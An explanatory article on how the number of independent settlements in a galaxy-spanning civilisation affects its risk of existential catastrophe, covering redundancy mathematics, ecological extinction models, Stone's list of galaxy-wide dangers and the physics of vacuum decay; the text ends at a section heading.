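# How the size of a galaxy-wide civilisation changes its chances of surviving or causing an existential catastrophe

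## Why would the size of a civilisation change its risk of destruction?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends a civilisation or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Most research on such events concerns one species on one planet. A smaller literature, scattered across philosophy, physics, ecology and internet forums, covers how the risk would change if that species settled other stars. A disaster confined to one star system could then no longer destroy the whole civilisation. But the civilisation would also contain more people, governments and machines, and any of them might start a disaster that spreads between stars.

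Spreading to more planets protects a civilisation from local disasters but gives it more places where a disaster that spreads could start. An asteroid large enough to wipe out a planet's population would end a civilisation that lived only there. If the civilisation had ten settlements of equal size around ten stars, the same asteroid would kill a tenth of the population, and the other nine settlements could eventually resettle the ruined planet. The extra settlements would not help against a machine that copied itself, travelled from star to star and attacked every inhabited planet it found, with no defence available. They would increase the risk, because somebody could build the machine in any of ten places instead of one. If the chance of that were one in a million per century in each place, it would be close to ten in a million for the ten together.

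Whether ten settlements are safer than one therefore depends on how likely each sort of disaster is. Spreading out makes a civilisation safer if it faces a high risk from asteroids and a low risk from its own inventors, but may make it less safe if those risks are reversed.

### Terms and symbols

A settlement is a self-sufficient, separately governed planet or star system, and N is the number of settlements. Self-sufficiency matters because an outpost that depends on shipments from Earth will die soon after Earth does. Separate government matters because each government makes its own decision about whether to allow a dangerous experiment, and any of them may get it wrong, whereas a single authority ruling two planets can ban the experiment on both with one decision.

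A local catastrophe destroys only one settlement, and q is the chance per century that a given settlement suffers one. A galaxy-wide catastrophe destroys every settlement, wherever it starts, and g is the chance per century that a given settlement starts one. Even a settlement whose own people never take a risk is therefore exposed to the risk of a galaxy-wide catastrophe starting at any other settlement.

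| Symbol | Meaning | In the example above |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of settlements | Ten |
| q | Chance per century that a given settlement suffers a local catastrophe | An asteroid hits that planet |
| g | Chance per century that a given settlement starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe | Somebody there builds the machine |

Not all writers define existential catastrophe the same way. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, uses "galactic x-risk" to mean an event that could ruin the long-term prospects of a spacefaring civilisation, however large it has grown. An event can meet this definition without destroying every settlement. For example, self-copying machines that killed most civilisations and kept new ones from arising would qualify, even if a few hidden outposts survived.

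Stone also describes a middle group of dangers, which reach beyond a single planetary system but don't cover the whole galaxy. An exploding star can irradiate several neighbouring systems. A quasar, the extremely bright region around a giant black hole that is swallowing gas, could drive a wind that strips the atmospheres from planets across the inner galaxy. Such events threaten a whole civilisation only while it fits within their reach. A civilisation can eventually outgrow this threat, but it has to spread further than it would to outgrow the threat from an asteroid.

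The risks to different settlements are independent when the fall of one doesn't change the chances of the others falling. If two settlements each have a one in ten chance of falling in a given century, and the risks are independent, the chance that both fall in that century is one in a hundred. Asteroid risks are nearly independent, since an asteroid that hits one planet doesn't affect planets around other stars. Correlated risks tend to strike or spare settlements together. Risks can be correlated because a war or disease spreads from one world to the next, or because settlements share a weakness. For example, a hundred planets that run the same faulty software may all fail in the same year, even if no ships travel between them.

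A convenient unit of exposure to risk is the settlement-century, which is one settlement existing for one century. Ten settlements that last three centuries accumulate thirty of them. Accident statistics use worker-hours in much the same way, because a factory with a thousand employees will usually have more injuries in a week than a workshop with five, even if both are equally careful.

### The scale of the Milky Way

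The Milky Way contains between 100 and 400 billion stars, in a disc roughly 100,000 light years across. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres, and no known signal travels faster than light. If only one star in four had a settlement, the number of settlements, N, could still be in the tens of billions.

These distances make conversation slow. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a question and its reply take about eight and a half years. A message from one edge of the disc to the other takes 100,000 years and the reply takes as long again, which together is about two thirds of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

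Physical help travels more slowly than messages. Even if ships could reach a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any yet built, help could arrive within a century of a settlement's call only from neighbours within about nine light years. That assumes the neighbour launches a ship on the day it receives the call. Roughly half a dozen other star systems are that close to the Sun. For the first century of a crisis, a settlement would therefore depend on itself and a handful of neighbours, and the billions of other settlements could do nothing for it until long afterwards. They could still resettle the place once the danger had passed, which would be enough to keep the civilisation going but would not save the people who had lived there.

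The same delays also increase the risk, because a government cannot supervise settlements if it hears about events there centuries late. Stone treats distant settlements as separate actors because the space between them is so large that the galaxy would hold potentially millions of civilisations, each able to do something disastrous by itself. There would also be little time for a warning if a disaster spread at nearly the speed of light, since news of it would arrive only shortly before the disaster.

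Distance can also protect a civilisation. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that long journeys between inhabited worlds would make war difficult and very likely pointless, as they once did between Europe and the Americas. The comparison is awkward because Europeans conquered much of the Americas after 1492, but the underlying point is reasonable. If an attacker needs decades or centuries to arrive, the target may have time to prepare.

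### From "eggs in one basket" to the vulnerable universe

The usual argument for settling space as a safety measure is that a single disaster could destroy humanity while everyone lives on one planet. Elon Musk, its best-known living advocate, has long presented a settlement on Mars as insurance against the loss of Earth. In 2025 he set out plans for his rocket company, SpaceX, to build a self-sustaining civilisation there. In a response posted that June in *JordanStone's Quick takes*, Stone worried that just one of thousands of independent, advanced colonies could create vast numbers of suffering digital minds.

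Rendall argues for space settlement because humanity, like other species, seems more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. The essay responds to the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for working to reduce it, because a civilisation that escapes one danger will probably fall to the next. The case recovers if the present is a "time of perils" that will soon give way to much safer centuries, but Thorstad thinks this is probably false. Rendall replies that space settlement might bring about those safer centuries.

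People who care about the far future want a very large civilisation partly for safety and partly because it could contain so many people. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* reports a calculation by the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković that about 10^46 people could come into existence per century if humanity settled the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. With so many potential lives at stake, they would mind a great deal if a civilisation's size turned out to be dangerous.

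In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that extra planets protect humanity only from risks that strike them independently. Rendall quotes the passage in which Ord lists the exceptions. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat correlated between planets, while hostile artificial intelligence and vacuum decay are almost completely correlated. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

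On that view, extra settlements don't protect against some dangers, but they do no harm. The argument that they do harm is older than Ord's book. It appears in the comments on *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter* (JoshuaZ, 2015), a post about what astronomers could learn about the Great Filter, the name for whatever stops intelligent life from spreading between the stars. One commenter objected to the common assumption that colonies must lower the risk, arguing that the catastrophes that matter are those that do not stop locally, and that people probably cause most of the largest ones. On this argument, the further humanity spreads, the more likely someone is to set off a catastrophe that kills everybody. Another reader answered that the same number of people will take the same number of risks whether they live close together or far apart. That is correct for a fixed population,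 but settling a galaxy would almost certainly increase the population.

The novelist Charlie Stross gave a vivid version of the idea in a post the same year. He borrowed the word "griefers" from online games, where it means players who ruin the game for others because they enjoy it. In his scenario, one civilisation of griefers sends out a single self-copying probe, programmed to build lasers and fire on any planet that shows signs of technology. This keeps the galaxy empty of interplanetary civilisations for as long as its stars burn. In *Beware general visible prey*, published that April, the economist Robin Hanson (2015) quotes Stross's post at the start of a discussion of future filters. Stross was explaining why nobody seems to be out there, but his scenario also matters to a civilisation deciding how large to become. As Stone argued a decade later, dispersal across many colonies and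 a huge population may be a disadvantage.

Two academic critics of space settlement, Phil Torres in the journal *Futures* (2018) and the political scientist Daniel Deudney in the book *Dark Skies* (2020), reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Both argued that expansion would make humanity less secure, with war between worlds as a central fear. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls that picture largely flawed and warns that people may take such doubts too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Much of this disagreement depends on how distant societies would behave towards one another, which nobody can observe.

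Stone's version depends less on political forecasts. It first appeared in April 2024, in a comment under Rendall's essay. Stone assumed that some technologies will defeat any defence, that one colony is enough to create them, that no central government can watch colonies light years apart, and that more colonies make the invention more likely. In a longer post in June 2025, Stone added a list of possible galaxy-wide catastrophes and concluded that, without extremely effective government, somebody would almost inevitably cause one. The post's title suggests a stronger claim than Stone intended, since Stone explained in a comment eight days later that "probably" meant a chance of just over 50 per cent.

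In a reply to Stone's essay, Ord wrote that a galactic civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century, at least from dangers that nobody can defend against. A single planet would take ten trillion years to accumulate as much risk, more than 700 times the present age of the universe. Ord had long thought that settlements should share a constitution forbidding attacks on one another, but he had not noticed that the risk of accidents would multiply even if every settlement meant well and followed the rules. He considered this argument more robust than the ones about space wars. He then added a small numerical model in which the total risk first falls and then rises as the number of planets grows.

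*Destroying the universe* reaches a related conclusion from physics, but only for one danger. If empty space is unstable and somebody can trigger its decay on purpose, any sufficiently advanced civilisation could destroy most of the future's value on its own. That is a reason against letting everyone settle space as they please.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog later named the idea the "vulnerable universe hypothesis". Stone adopted the phrase in a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (19 February 2026), and admitted there that the first post had described a tremendous threat and left the solutions very open.

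## How do more settlements and more people improve the odds of survival?

If each settlement has a chance q of failing in a given century, and local catastrophes strike settlements independently, the chance that all N settlements fail in the same century is q^N. If q is 10 per cent, a civilisation with one settlement has a one in ten chance of ending that century, while a civilisation with six has a one in a million chance. This gain in safety comes from redundancy, since the civilisation ends only if every settlement fails in the same period.

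The table extends the calculation over longer periods. It assumes that the survivors resettle every ruined place before the next century begins.

| Settlements | Chance that all fail in one century | Average time until all fail | Chance that all fail at some point in a million centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 years | Practically certain |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | Practically certain |
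| 6 | 1 in a million | 100 million years | 63 per cent |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 trillion years | 1 in 10,000 |

A million centuries is 100 million years, a small part of the Sun's remaining life. Ten settlements would probably last much longer than that. But no fixed number of settlements is enough to survive forever, because even a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction per century eventually leads to extinction.

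How many settlements a civilisation needs depends heavily on q. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) proposes founding one settlement every 100,000 years to manage the risk of extinction, and supposes that a few would be enough. That schedule is reasonable if q is about one in 100,000, because a lone planet would have only a 1 per cent chance of failing before the second settlement was ready. If q were 10 per cent, the planet would almost certainly fail within 10,000 years.

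Since only self-sufficient settlements count towards N, it matters how soon a new one can survive alone. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives an example in which Earth's population has a 1 per cent chance of dying out over the next hundred years. A settlement that was already self-sufficient, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving if Earth's population died out, would lower the chance of total extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become self-sufficient, the reduction would be only 0.63 points, because the settlement could not prevent extinction if the disaster came before then.

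### Could a civilisation last for ever?

A civilisation that keeps adding settlements can have a better chance of surviving than one with any fixed number. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) imagined someone who stores data on one hard drive, adds another drive each year and replaces any that fail. If each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the data have a 28.9 per cent chance of lasting for ever. For a civilisation that starts with one settlement and adds one per century, with q at 10 per cent, the same calculation gives an 89 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Nearly all the risk comes in the first century, when there is only one settlement.

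A civilisation can have some chance of lasting for ever even if it adds settlements more slowly than one per century. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, looked for the slowest growth that leaves such a chance. Their argument applies to anything that can copy itself, including a civilisation that founds settlements.

Let N(t) be the number of settlements in century t. The chance that they all fail in that century is q^N(t), so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − q^N(t). The chance of surviving every century is the product of all these terms:

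P = (1 − q^N(1)) × (1 − q^N(2)) × (1 − q^N(3)) × …

If N never changes, every term is the same number below one, so their infinite product is zero. If N grows, the terms get closer to one, and the product stays above zero whenever the failure chances q^N(t) have a finite sum over all centuries.

This is because, after some century, the remaining failure chances add up to less than a half. The chance of ever failing after that can't exceed their sum, so a civilisation that gets that far has at least an even chance of surviving from then on. Only a finite number of centuries come before that point, and the chance of surviving them all may be small but is above zero. The chance of surviving indefinitely is the product of these two chances, so it is also above zero.

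To make the total finite with a slow-growing N(t), Sandberg and Armstrong chose a logarithm, N(t) = log_a(t), which is the power to which a fixed number a must be raised to give t. Then q^N(t) equals t raised to the power log_a(q). If a lies between 1 and 1/q, that power is below −1, so the failure chances shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If a is larger than 1/q, the number of settlements still grows without limit, but too slowly to keep the sum finite, and the civilisation eventually fails.

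With q at 10 per cent, a must be less than ten. If a is the square root of ten, N(t) is twice the base-ten logarithm of t, and the chance of failure in century t is 1/t². With N(t) rounded up to a whole number, the civilisation needs one settlement for its first three centuries, two until the tenth, three until the 31st and four until the hundredth. It needs 12 in the millionth century and 18 in the billionth, by which time the universe would be about eight times its present age. A civilisation that kept to this schedule would have about a 66 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

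Most of the work would be repair. If a tenth of the settlements fail each century, the surviving nine tenths must multiply by about 1.11, or 1/(1 − q), to get back to the original number. Every nine survivors must therefore found about one new settlement between them each century, plus a very occasional extra one. (Sandberg and Armstrong's own formula gives a rate of 1/q, which would be ten, because it uses the share of copies destroyed in place of the share that survives.)

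The requirement is weaker still if settlements become safer over time. Suppose q falls in proportion to 1/√t. The chance that three settlements all fail then falls as t^−1.5, which has a finite sum, so three settlements would be enough as long as the survivors kept replacing any losses within a century. If q falls faster than 1/t, even a single settlement has some chance of lasting forever.

Making settlements independent is much harder than adding more of them, and Turyshev concludes that separation protects only against specified dangers. But a civilisation can tolerate some shared risk. Sandberg and Armstrong describe a case where a fraction of the copies always live or die together, while the rest are independent. If half the settlements shared their fate, a civilisation with 18 would be as safe as one with ten independent settlements. Even if it had to square the number of settlements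 to make up for correlation, it would need only 324 in the billionth century under the schedule above.

Extra copies can't make up for a risk that strikes all of them at once and never declines. Sandberg and Armstrong call these common-mode risks, and expect them in reality to be a greater threat than every copy happening to fail separately in the same period. Suppose six settlements face, in addition to their separate risks, a one in a million chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone, such as vacuum decay. Their total risk is about two in a million per century. A seventh settlement lowers it to 1.1 in a million, but more settlements can't bring it below one in a million. Over a million centuries, the civilisation would have at least a 63 per cent chance of ending. Eubanks likewise concluded that any constant yearly chance of universal destruction, however small, reduces the chance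 of lasting for ever to zero. These calculations also assume that the shared risk stays the same as settlements multiply, which Stone and Ord dispute.

Some common-mode risks come from the copying system itself. A fault in how it detects lost copies could mean that they are never replaced. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent systems and having other systems monitor them, so that the whole grows slowly like a tree, replacing broken leaves and sometimes whole branches. For settlements, this might mean that several neighbours independently check whether a world has gone silent, and each is prepared to send a ship. These precautions don't protect against outside dangers, and beyond a certain point making more copies brings no further advantage.

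Physics also limits the growth of N. Nothing can spread faster than light, so the volume available to a civilisation grows at most with the cube of time. The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach, and matter itself may not last for ever. If N grew only logarithmically, it would not reach any of these limits for a very long time.

### Resettlement

The calculations so far assume that survivors refill every ruined place within a century. Ecologists have studied what happens when replacement is slower. Some butterflies live in small groups in separate meadows, where a storm or a disease in their food plants can wipe out a whole group. The species persists because a few butterflies occasionally reach an empty meadow and start a new group. In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins coined the word "metapopulation" for a population made up of such groups,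 in a model of insect pests in farm fields.

In the standard version of Levins's model, p is the fraction of suitable places that are occupied, e is the rate at which occupied places die out, and c is the rate at which each occupied place would found new ones if all the others were empty. The occupied fraction changes at the rate

dp/dt = c × p × (1 − p) − e × p.

The first term counts new foundings, which become rarer as places fill up, and the second counts losses. The two balance when p = 1 − e/c. If a tenth of settlements die out per century and each founds new ones at a rate of one every two centuries, the civilisation stabilises with 80 per cent of its places occupied. If recolonisation does not outpace local extinction (c is no larger than e), the only balance is at zero and the whole population dies out.

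For a settlement that lasts ten centuries on average, this means founding more than one lasting successor in its lifetime. Travel time alone would not prevent that, since a trip to a neighbouring star at a tenth of the speed of light would take only a small part of those ten centuries. The greater difficulty may be how long a young settlement takes to become rich enough to send out its own ships.

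A small civilisation loses much of the benefit of redundancy if it is slow to replace lost settlements. Suppose it has two settlements, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing per century, and rebuilding a lost one takes five centuries. Each time one fails, the other has a 41 per cent chance of failing before the first is rebuilt. The risk of losing both is therefore much greater than the one in a hundred chance that both fail in the same century.

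A civilisation that founds settlements more slowly than it loses them might not notice for a long time that it is dying out. If it had 10,000 settlements among a much larger number of empty but habitable places, and each century lost 10 per cent of its settlements and founded new ones equal to 9 per cent, the total would shrink by about 1 per cent a century. It would take roughly 92,000 years to fall to a single settlement. Starting with 100,000 settlements would add only about 23,000 years. Conservation biologists call this kind of delayed disappearance an extinction debt.

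Resettlement in a galaxy would also be patchy. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models of galactic settlement in which stars drift and settlements last a limited time. These models produce clusters of settled worlds separated by empty regions. A world at the edge of an empty region might wait much longer to be resettled than one inside a cluster, which would have many neighbours able to resettle it. An average for the whole galaxy could therefore hide groups of settlements that were slowly dying out.

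Anders Sandberg, in a manuscript called *Grand Futures*, used a similar model in which settlements appear and disappear at random. In the textbook form of such a birth-death model, each settlement founds another at a rate b and dies at a rate d. If b is larger than d and there is unlimited room, the chance that a civilisation starting with n settlements ever dies out is (d/b)^n. If foundings are twice as frequent as deaths, a civilisation starting with one settlement has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, and one starting with ten has about one chance in a thousand. Sandberg found that on fairly reasonable assumptions about these rates, a civilisation could expect to last as long as the stars shine, or longer, without making each settlement very safe. But the model treats the settlements' risks as fully independent, so it leaves out the common-mode risks that he and Armstrong thought would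 dominate.

Resettlement requires contact, which also spreads diseases and wars. Ord noted in *The Precipice* that regions that can never affect one another would be truly independent but could not resettle one another. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) predicts that conflict will become more likely as separate groups multiply, and favours moving a whole civilisation together if it must leave its star. For redundancy alone, the safest arrangement would probably be settlements that rarely exchange people or software but can tell when a neighbouring settlement has died out.

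### More people or more places?

A civilisation can also grow by adding people to the planets it already has. The simplest reason to think that a large population is safer in itself is that more people would survive a disaster that killed a given share of them. If a disaster killed 99.999 per cent of the 8 billion people now on Earth, 80,000 would survive. In a world of 8 million people, a disaster that killed the same share would leave only 80, possibly too few to continue the species.

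The minimum viable population depends on how it is defined. Ecologists often define it as the smallest population with, say, a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century or a 99 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction, estimated that a group would need 100 to 1,000 people for enough genetic diversity, given a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group could still survive. She points out that some 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

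Surviving a disaster takes more than genetic diversity. Rodriguez's best guess is that the chance of extinction passes 50 per cent as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000, because small, scattered groups might fail to grow food or be wiped out by drought or disease. The threshold could be higher in space, because a space habitat must keep its machines working, whereas survivors on Earth could return to farming. Turyshev calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people, growing by 1 per cent a year, would need about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per person every year.

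A larger population helps only if some people can survive a disaster that kills most of the others. Hanson (2007) compared two extremes in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. In the first, everyone has about the same ability to resist, so a disaster either leaves much of the population alive or kills everybody. In the second, people differ greatly in where they live, how healthy they are and what they have stored, so a few survive even very severe disasters.

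The estimated risk depends heavily on how much resistance is assumed to vary. Hanson extended the pattern of deaths in past wars to far larger disasters, and assumed that humanity would need 100 survivors living close together. If resistance was all-or-nothing, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone was roughly one in a thousand per year. If resistance varied widely, the chance of one that left fewer than 100 people alive was about one in 500,000 per year. Nobody has observed disasters of this size, so the figures mainly illustrate the effect of the assumption. Hanson called the analysis very crude. He also warned that humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered around the world and unable to come together.

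Even if resistance varies widely, adding people is an inefficient way to protect humanity. In Hanson's example, doubling the population makes a disaster that leaves too few survivors about 25 per cent less frequent. By the same rule, the population would have to grow about 275-fold to make such disasters ten times rarer. Adding one independent settlement has the same effect when q is 10 per cent. Halving the number of survivors that humanity needs would help as much as doubling the population, so Hanson suggests well-stocked refuges and perhaps stores of genetic material. If everyone has the same resistance, these preparations help little, and the only protection is to prevent the disaster.

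Rodriguez illustrates the advantage of separate groups with an example. Suppose 8 million people survive a catastrophe, and every group they form has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, whatever its size. If the 8 million form eight groups of a million, the chance that all the groups die out is 92 per cent. With 80 groups of 100,000, it falls to 45 per cent, and with 800 groups of 10,000, to about one in 3,000.

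The comparison slightly understates the safety of large groups, which should be less likely to die out than small ones. Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of a million would have a 99 per cent chance of leaving practically no survivors. Dividing people further also stops helping once groups are too small to sustain themselves. Within those limits, a given number of people is safer in many groups that survive or die out independently than in a few large ones.

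Ecologists have worked out more precisely which risks a large population protects against. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, calculated how the average time to extinction grows with the largest population an environment can support. He compared the effects of random variation in individual births and deaths, good and bad years that affect every animal alike, and sudden catastrophes that kill a large share of the population. How fast the time to extinction grows also depends on whether the population would grow or shrink in the long run after allowing for these shocks.

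Larger populations are much less likely to die out through chance differences in how well individuals survive and reproduce. When this is the only threat, the average time to extinction grows almost exponentially with K, the largest population that the environment supports. It is proportional to e^(aK)/K, where a is twice the average growth rate divided by the variance in individual success. If a population tends to grow by 2 per cent a year and this variance is one, raising K from 500 to 1,000 multiplies the expected time to extinction more than 200 million times.

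A larger population helps much less when good and bad years affect everybody together, because the time to extinction then grows only as a power of K. If the average growth rate equals its variance from year to year, doubling K only about doubles the time. A population of billions is already almost completely protected from individual bad luck, so adding people can help further only by protecting against shared shocks, where the benefit is smaller. But independent settlements resemble the separate animals in Lande's model. Each survives or fails separately, so adding more increases the time to extinction almost exponentially, as long as resettlement outpaces loss.

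With sudden catastrophes, the expected time to extinction also follows a power law in K, and it can rise steeply if the population has time to recover. Lande considers catastrophes that each kill about 86 per cent of the population. At 2 per cent growth a year, the survivors would take about a century to recover. If such catastrophes come less often than about once every 320 years on average, the expected time to extinction grows more than proportionally with K. Lande concluded that several earlier writers had been too pessimistic about populations that tend to grow.

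Having more people delays extinction very little if the population tends to shrink. If its long-run rate of decline is 1 per cent a year, multiplying its starting size by a hundred delays extinction by only about 460 years. The time to extinction grows with the logarithm of K, which is also why ten times as many settlements added so little time to the dying civilisation described earlier.

In Lande's model, every catastrophe leaves some survivors. A population of 8 billion would have to suffer twelve catastrophes, with almost no recovery in between, to die out. The model therefore can't represent an all-or-nothing disaster, in which extra people offer no protection. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) criticised standard extinction models more broadly for treating catastrophes too simply.

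### If anyone could destroy a settlement

*Optimized O'Neill/Glaser Model for Human Population of Space* presents a model that combines population with the number of settlements, and predicts that humanity will probably destroy itself within a lifetime unless it spreads into space. Curreri, who worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, first imagines giving everyone on Earth a red button that would kill everyone on the planet. Among six billion people, somebody would press it almost at once. Curreri then asks how quickly technology is bringing the world towards that situation.

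The annual risk to a single planet in this model is the number of people able to cause extinction multiplied by the chance that each will try. Curreri takes that chance from the rate of murder-suicide, about 2.5 per million people per year. He estimates that ten people had that power in 1950, five in the United States and five in the Soviet Union. For 2010 he assumes 1,000, based on the growth of the world economy and the falling cost of nuclear weapons. He then projects the same exponential growth forward. The annual risk rises from about one in 500 in 2009 to one in ten in 2060, and approaches certainty around 2090.

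Those dates depend on weak estimates. The world economy had grown about tenfold, and the cost of developing a bomb had fallen about a hundredfold. Multiplying the two would give 10,000 people in 2010, not 1,000, and Curreri calls his figure a rough guess. Murder-suicide is also a poor guide to how leaders with nuclear weapons behave. Most such killings involve a few people who know one another, whereas a leader usually needs others to cooperate to start a nuclear war.

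Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against the model, because its assumptions imply a total chance of self-inflicted extinction between 1950 and 2026 of only about 11 per cent. Destructive power could plausibly spread to more people as technology becomes cheaper, but the model gives no good reason to believe in a deadline near 2090.

Curreri next divides people among separate habitats and assumes that an attacker can destroy only their own. In the most extreme case, a billion people all have buttons, and about 2,334 of them press theirs in a year. He calculates that humanity would probably die out within a decade if it had 50 habitats or fewer, but that with 150 the annual chance of extinction would be only one in half a million.

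It is also wrong, because the formula treats every possible split of attackers among habitats as equally likely. With two attackers and two habitats, both attackers may live in the first habitat, both in the second, or one in each. Curreri gives each outcome a chance of one in three. But if each attacker is equally likely to live in either habitat, the chance of one in each is one in two, just as two coin tosses give one head and one tail half the time. The error becomes much larger with bigger numbers. If 2,334 attackers are spread at random among 150 habitats, there are about 16 per habitat on average, and the chance that at least one habitat has none is about one in 40,000.

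A thousand habitats would do better in the first year, with about 97 expected to escape. The survivors would then have to replace nine tenths of the civilisation before the next year's attacks. Curreri's calculation covers one year at a time and doesn't include these losses or the rebuilding, so it can't show that a civilisation would last.

The building plan in the same work provides a more believable case for many habitats. It uses an earlier cost model by Curreri and M. K. Detweiler, in which starting with small habitats is cheaper. By year 30, the plan could produce about 300 habitats of 2,000 people each. If all 600,000 residents had buttons and pressed them at the murder-suicide rate, about one or two habitats would fail each year. The chance of losing all 300 in the same year would be practically zero.

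If the same 600,000 people lived in three habitats, each habitat would have about a 39 per cent chance of failing in a year, and the chance of losing all three would be about 6 per cent. When any resident can destroy their habitat, q rises with the habitat's population, so dividing a fixed population into smaller settlements makes each one safer as well as increasing their number. This advantage lasts only while residents cannot destroy habitats other than their own.

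## Which catastrophes could destroy every settlement at once?

Most dangers humanity faces today could not spread beyond one planet. Stone sorts dangers by how far they reach and puts volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, runaway greenhouse warming, chemical warfare and nuclear war in this group. Nuclear weapons work in space, but an attacker would have to hit every inhabited planet, moon and space station.

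Dangers from stars reach further, but a civilisation that spreads far enough can survive them. They include exploding stars, very violent flares, failed attempts to engineer a longer life for a star, and collisions between neutron stars, the dense remnants that some explosions leave behind.

To threaten a whole galaxy, a disaster generally has to renew itself as it spreads. Someone with a laser that could burn a planet in another star system would still have to fire it at every settlement in turn, whereas a self-copying probe like the one in Stross's story would need only one launch. Stone points out that almost anything able to destroy one star system would threaten the galaxy if someone used it millions of times. The classification does not distinguish between natural and artificial dangers, because an advanced civilisation might be able to cause almost anything that happens in nature.

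Stone lists ten dangers that might cross a galaxy. For each one, Stone gives personal guesses, as percentages, of the chance that it is physically possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation once it had started.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
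| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interaction with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Societal collapse or loss of values | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

If the ten rows were independent, the chance that at least one danger was both real and lethal would be above 99 per cent. But the rows overlap a great deal. A hostile superintelligence or an alien civilisation would need some means of destruction, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay, so those rows partly count the same dangers twice. Stone had also become less confident by February 2026. The sequel, which opens with an *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, gives a 20 to 70 per cent chance that such dangers are real and able to destroy a galactic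 civilisation, with Stone's estimate varying from day to day.

Some of the ten catastrophes would not become more likely as a civilisation grew. Another universe could collide with ours however many settlements there were, and aliens might attack a civilisation with only one settlement. Societal collapse could ruin a galaxy, but there is no obvious way for a collapse at one settlement to destroy all the others. Growth multiplies the danger only from catastrophes that somebody in a single settlement could start and the others could not stop, and vacuum decay is the clearest candidate.

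### How vacuum decay would work

Physicists describe space as full of fields, and particles as small disturbances in them. The vacuum is the state with no particles, in which the fields have settled down. One of these fields, the Higgs, gives electrons and other elementary particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field's present value to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back if it is pushed a little way up the slope.

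There may be a deeper valley beyond the hill, where the Higgs field would be stronger and its energy lower. If so, our vacuum is a false vacuum, also called metastable because it can last a very long time but is not the lowest-energy state. The field could cross into the deeper valley in one small region by quantum tunnelling, a random process in which a system passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Somebody might also push it over the hill by concentrating enough energy in the right form. Either event would create a bubble of true vacuum.

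Most such bubbles would shrink and vanish. Creating the wall of a bubble costs energy in proportion to its area, while converting the space inside releases energy in proportion to its volume. Doubling the radius multiplies the cost by four and the gain by eight, so the gain wins if the bubble is large enough. If the wall costs an energy σ per unit of area, and the conversion releases an energy ε per unit of volume, the total energy of a bubble of radius R is

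E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

The energy of a vacuum-decay bubble rises with its radius R until R reaches the critical radius, 2σ/ε, and then falls. Here σ is the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall, and ε is the difference in energy density between the vacuum outside and the vacuum inside. Because a bubble tends towards lower energy, it shrinks if it is below the critical radius and grows if it is above it. The energy released by growth drives the wall outwards at close to the speed of light.

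The formula assumes that the bubble's wall is thin. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, simulated the Higgs field without that assumption and found a similar threshold. Bubbles that were too small or too weak dissolved, and the others expanded without limit.

A settlement in the path of the wall would have almost no warning, and a shelter would not help, because the wall would change the particles the shelter was made of. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside the bubble. Coleman and De Luccia (1980) considered whether some unfamiliar form of life might eventually arise there, but found that the interior would probably collapse under gravity first. Strumia notes that the wall would continue to expand at the speed of light even if a black hole formed within the bubble, so the collapse would not save anybody outside.

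According to Strumia, intense beams striking a bubble's whole surface could, in theory, contain it. Most particles would become extremely heavy inside the bubble, so the beams would push its wall inwards. But in one of Strumia's examples, the bubble takes less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second to grow so large that holding it back would take more energy than it has released. The people who made the bubble would therefore need the beams in place beforehand. A settlement around another star could do nothing once the wall was on its way, and only places so distant that the expansion of the universe kept them out of reach would be safe.

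### Is our vacuum false?

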